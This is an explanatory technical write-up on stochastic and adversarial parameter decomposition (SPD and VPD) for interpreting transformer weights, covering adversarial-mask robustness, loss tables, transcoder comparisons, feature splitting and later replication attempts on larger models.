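Testing every combination of masks is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw r at random for each part. Their method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer that continues repeated patterns and to GPT-2 small on two sentences, one of which was "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball". The paper warns that when a decomposition covers only a small fraction of what a model does, training can write new computation into the unused parts. The resulting circuit may be smaller than the original model's, but it doesn't explain that model.

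Random masks also rarely produce the most harmful combinations. Suppose the output breaks only if ten particular parts have masks below one half and ten others have masks above it. If all twenty have an importance of 0, random masks will meet this condition about once in a million draws. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts r by gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence from the original output. Its method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), trains on both random and adversarial masks. When the researchers trained without the adversary, they could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

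They saw the same difference when they searched for the parts behind a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", their model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning with the importances themselves as masks left 14 parts, which were enough to predict the bracket but failed completely under adversarial masks. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "< u", pruning with adversarial masks kept 162 parts. A circuit that works when everything outside it is removed may therefore leave out most of the parts needed for the prediction when the others are only partly removed.

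Removing two of the 14 parts separately and then together also tests whether their effects add up. Removing one from the original model lowered the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint drop is 3.22, close to their sum of 3.18. On this measure, the two parts behave like the sum gate rather than an OR gate.

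### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each position, an average of 205 parts, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

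The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. None of the decomposed versions include the small remainder of the weights that the parts don't reproduce.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
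| Every part at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do less damage than complete removal because they leave a part with zero importance at half strength on average. When only the parts with importance above 0 remain, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The figure for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE was 10%, but that SAE replaced only one layer, whereas VPD decomposed the whole network except the embedding and unembedding matrices. The figures are only roughly comparable because the models are very different.

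VPD could score better in the lower rows of the table if its training loss included these masks. The researchers found that including them makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial, but doesn't mean that the decomposition has captured more of the model's computation. For each input, a different small set of parts can then reproduce the output without reflecting how the original network works. They leave these masks out of the loss so that the scores remain useful as a test.

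The output is much less stable under adversarial optimisation. The next table gives the KL divergence after different numbers of optimisation steps, where the adversary can weaken only parts that the method scores as at least partly unimportant.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the KL divergence from the original predictions to a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens is at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the model is therefore confidently wrong, and its predictions are worse than a uniform guess. The parts VPD found can mostly be removed under random masks and weak adversaries, but not in every combination.

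### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured how much the loss increased. At similar sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters.

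This comparison favoured VPD because VPD was trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained on the MLPs' outputs. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output and tested them in three ways. In the first, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In the second, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third, only one MLP was replaced at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

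| Training | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders, earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| Transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage in reconstruction disappears when the training objectives match. With 16 active features per MLP, for example, transcoders that received the original activations raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders did much worse when tested in a way they hadn't been trained for. Transcoders trained on inputs containing earlier errors seem to have learned to compensate for them instead of just reproducing each MLP, much as Braun and colleagues' output-only SAEs reached the right output in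 a different way.

The researchers attribute VPD's stability partly to its use of the original weights and nonlinearities, which gives each masked network the same form as the original. They also note that VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices, which resembles all three tests, so some of its stability may come from more varied training. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the three conditions would be a fairer comparison.

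Intruder detection tests how interpretable a part is by giving a language model several texts on which the part is active and one on which it isn't, and having it pick out the odd one. VPD's parts were competitive with the features of transcoders trained on MLP outputs and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Ignoring them is reasonable because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

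### Does the method avoid feature splitting?

Requiring parts to be removable in any combination should prevent the decomposition from splitting a mechanism into needlessly narrow parts. Suppose one mechanism in the network writes a vector of length 1, and the decomposition replaces it with ten parts, each of which writes the whole vector and counts as important on a different tenth of the inputs. If every mask equals its part's importance, only one part is active on each input and the output is correct. But the other nine parts have an importance of 0, so their masks can also be set to 1, and if all nine are, the output is ten times too large.

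The same argument rules out a decomposition that memorises the data, with a separate part for every training text. It also means that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on another input, a network with both sets should still give the right output on both.

To test for splitting, the researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of parts. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live parts, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Reconstruction and sparsity also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

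They also compared the directions that parts write in small and large decompositions, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the features in a per-layer transcoder with a dictionary of about 4,000, 57.0% had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7% of parts had more than one match. This is weaker evidence than the count of live parts, because VPD parts often have no close match even in a run of the same size, and a part without a match can't count as split.

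The researchers measured the low similarity between runs in a separate test with different seeds. For each feature or part, they found the most similar one in another run and averaged the similarities.

| Method | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
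| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

Requiring the parts to add up to the network's weights therefore didn't make the decomposition unique. The similarity between whole rank-one parts, which depends on both directions, rose from 0.01 before training to only 0.28 after it. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, causal importance has the same limitation as the effect of ablating an SAE feature, because it describes a part of one particular decomposition. But the low similarity could also mean that training hadn't fully converged on the best solution.

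### How much robustness is enough?

The KL divergence of 25.3 need not mean the whole decomposition is wrong, because robustness to every possible mask may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't need can still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 such circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, at random. Most of this noise cancels, so together they typically shift the logit by about 1. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions shifts it by about 50. We would normally say the network doesn't use these circuits on this input, but removing them selectively changes the output completely.

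When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit noise in a single text. The KL divergences in the table come from batches of 128 texts with 512 tokens each. Masks that ruin the predictions on all 128 texts are less likely to be exploiting noise, although an adversary that can adjust tens of thousands of values may still find some that do. The researchers think much greater robustness is achievable.

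One proposal is to base the required robustness on which ablations someone would realistically perform. For example, a person who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology might delete the parts that are important only in biology texts. The model should then behave as before on other subjects. This person is unlikely to choose the one combination that an adversary would need 160 steps to find. The standard is sensible for editing, but under it, whether a part counts as unimportant depends on which other parts someone might remove.

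Testing rank-one parts separately can also be too strict. If a mechanism consists of two rank-one parts, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even if nobody would want to separate them. The researchers group parts into larger mechanisms only after training, so the training loss can't account for these groups.

### Tests by other researchers

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on larger models while developing a rival method. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. Their method learns sparse features of the activations and uses them to switch parts of the weights on and off. It trains on the matrix's output instead of the whole model's output.

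They measured interpretability by intruder detection, where random guessing scores 0.2. To test editing, they chose an SAE feature, removed the parts that affected it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. They divided the result by the result for randomly chosen parts, so a score of 1 is no better than removing parts at random.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
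|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder detection, rival method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing one feature, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing one feature, rival method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the interpretability scores of VPD's parts were close to chance, and editing with these parts was no more precise than removing random ones. Ignoring importances below 0.1 had helped in the original study, but here the interpretability scores stayed near chance.

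These results may partly reflect poor tuning. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that the weight of the penalty on g usually needs extensive tuning for each model. They also trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original study. On Gemma, different VPD parts were often active on the same tokens, which suggests that the penalties hadn't separated them. But Cao and colleagues report that a version that adjusts the sparsity automatically didn't change their conclusions.

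The editing test also favours methods trained on the output of the matrix, because it counts every change in the SAE features there. VPD is trained to preserve only the final output, so its training doesn't penalise changes that have no effect on that output. The rival method doesn't require unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, or all the parts to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements after finding that they generally made a related method worse. Their results are evidence that VPD doesn't yet work reliably on larger models without careful tuning, but they don't show that the rival method's parts are more removable.

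An edit in the original study was more successful. The researchers changed the output of a single part so that the model would complete emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. They compared this edit with a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small correction to the same matrix. With ten training examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, fine-tuning did better on both. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour for which the model has specialised parts.

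The computation VPD requires is another obstacle to using it on larger models. The network that predicts causal importance is itself an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations of the whole model, including those at later positions in the text. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was used to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues had used a tiny separate network for each part, which was enough for their toy models.

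In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter objected that the paper's method, VPD, seems to depend on each part being important for only a few tokens. The commenter added that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are used almost everywhere, such as a pair that makes the model attend to the previous token, but agreed that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

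The penalty explains why. Suppose two rank-one parts are both always important, and together they copy a plane of activation space unchanged. Rotating the pair changes neither their sum nor the penalty, so the loss can't determine which pair the network uses, as with SAE features that share a plane. Two circuits that are active on different inputs don't have this problem, because the penalty is lower when each has its own part.
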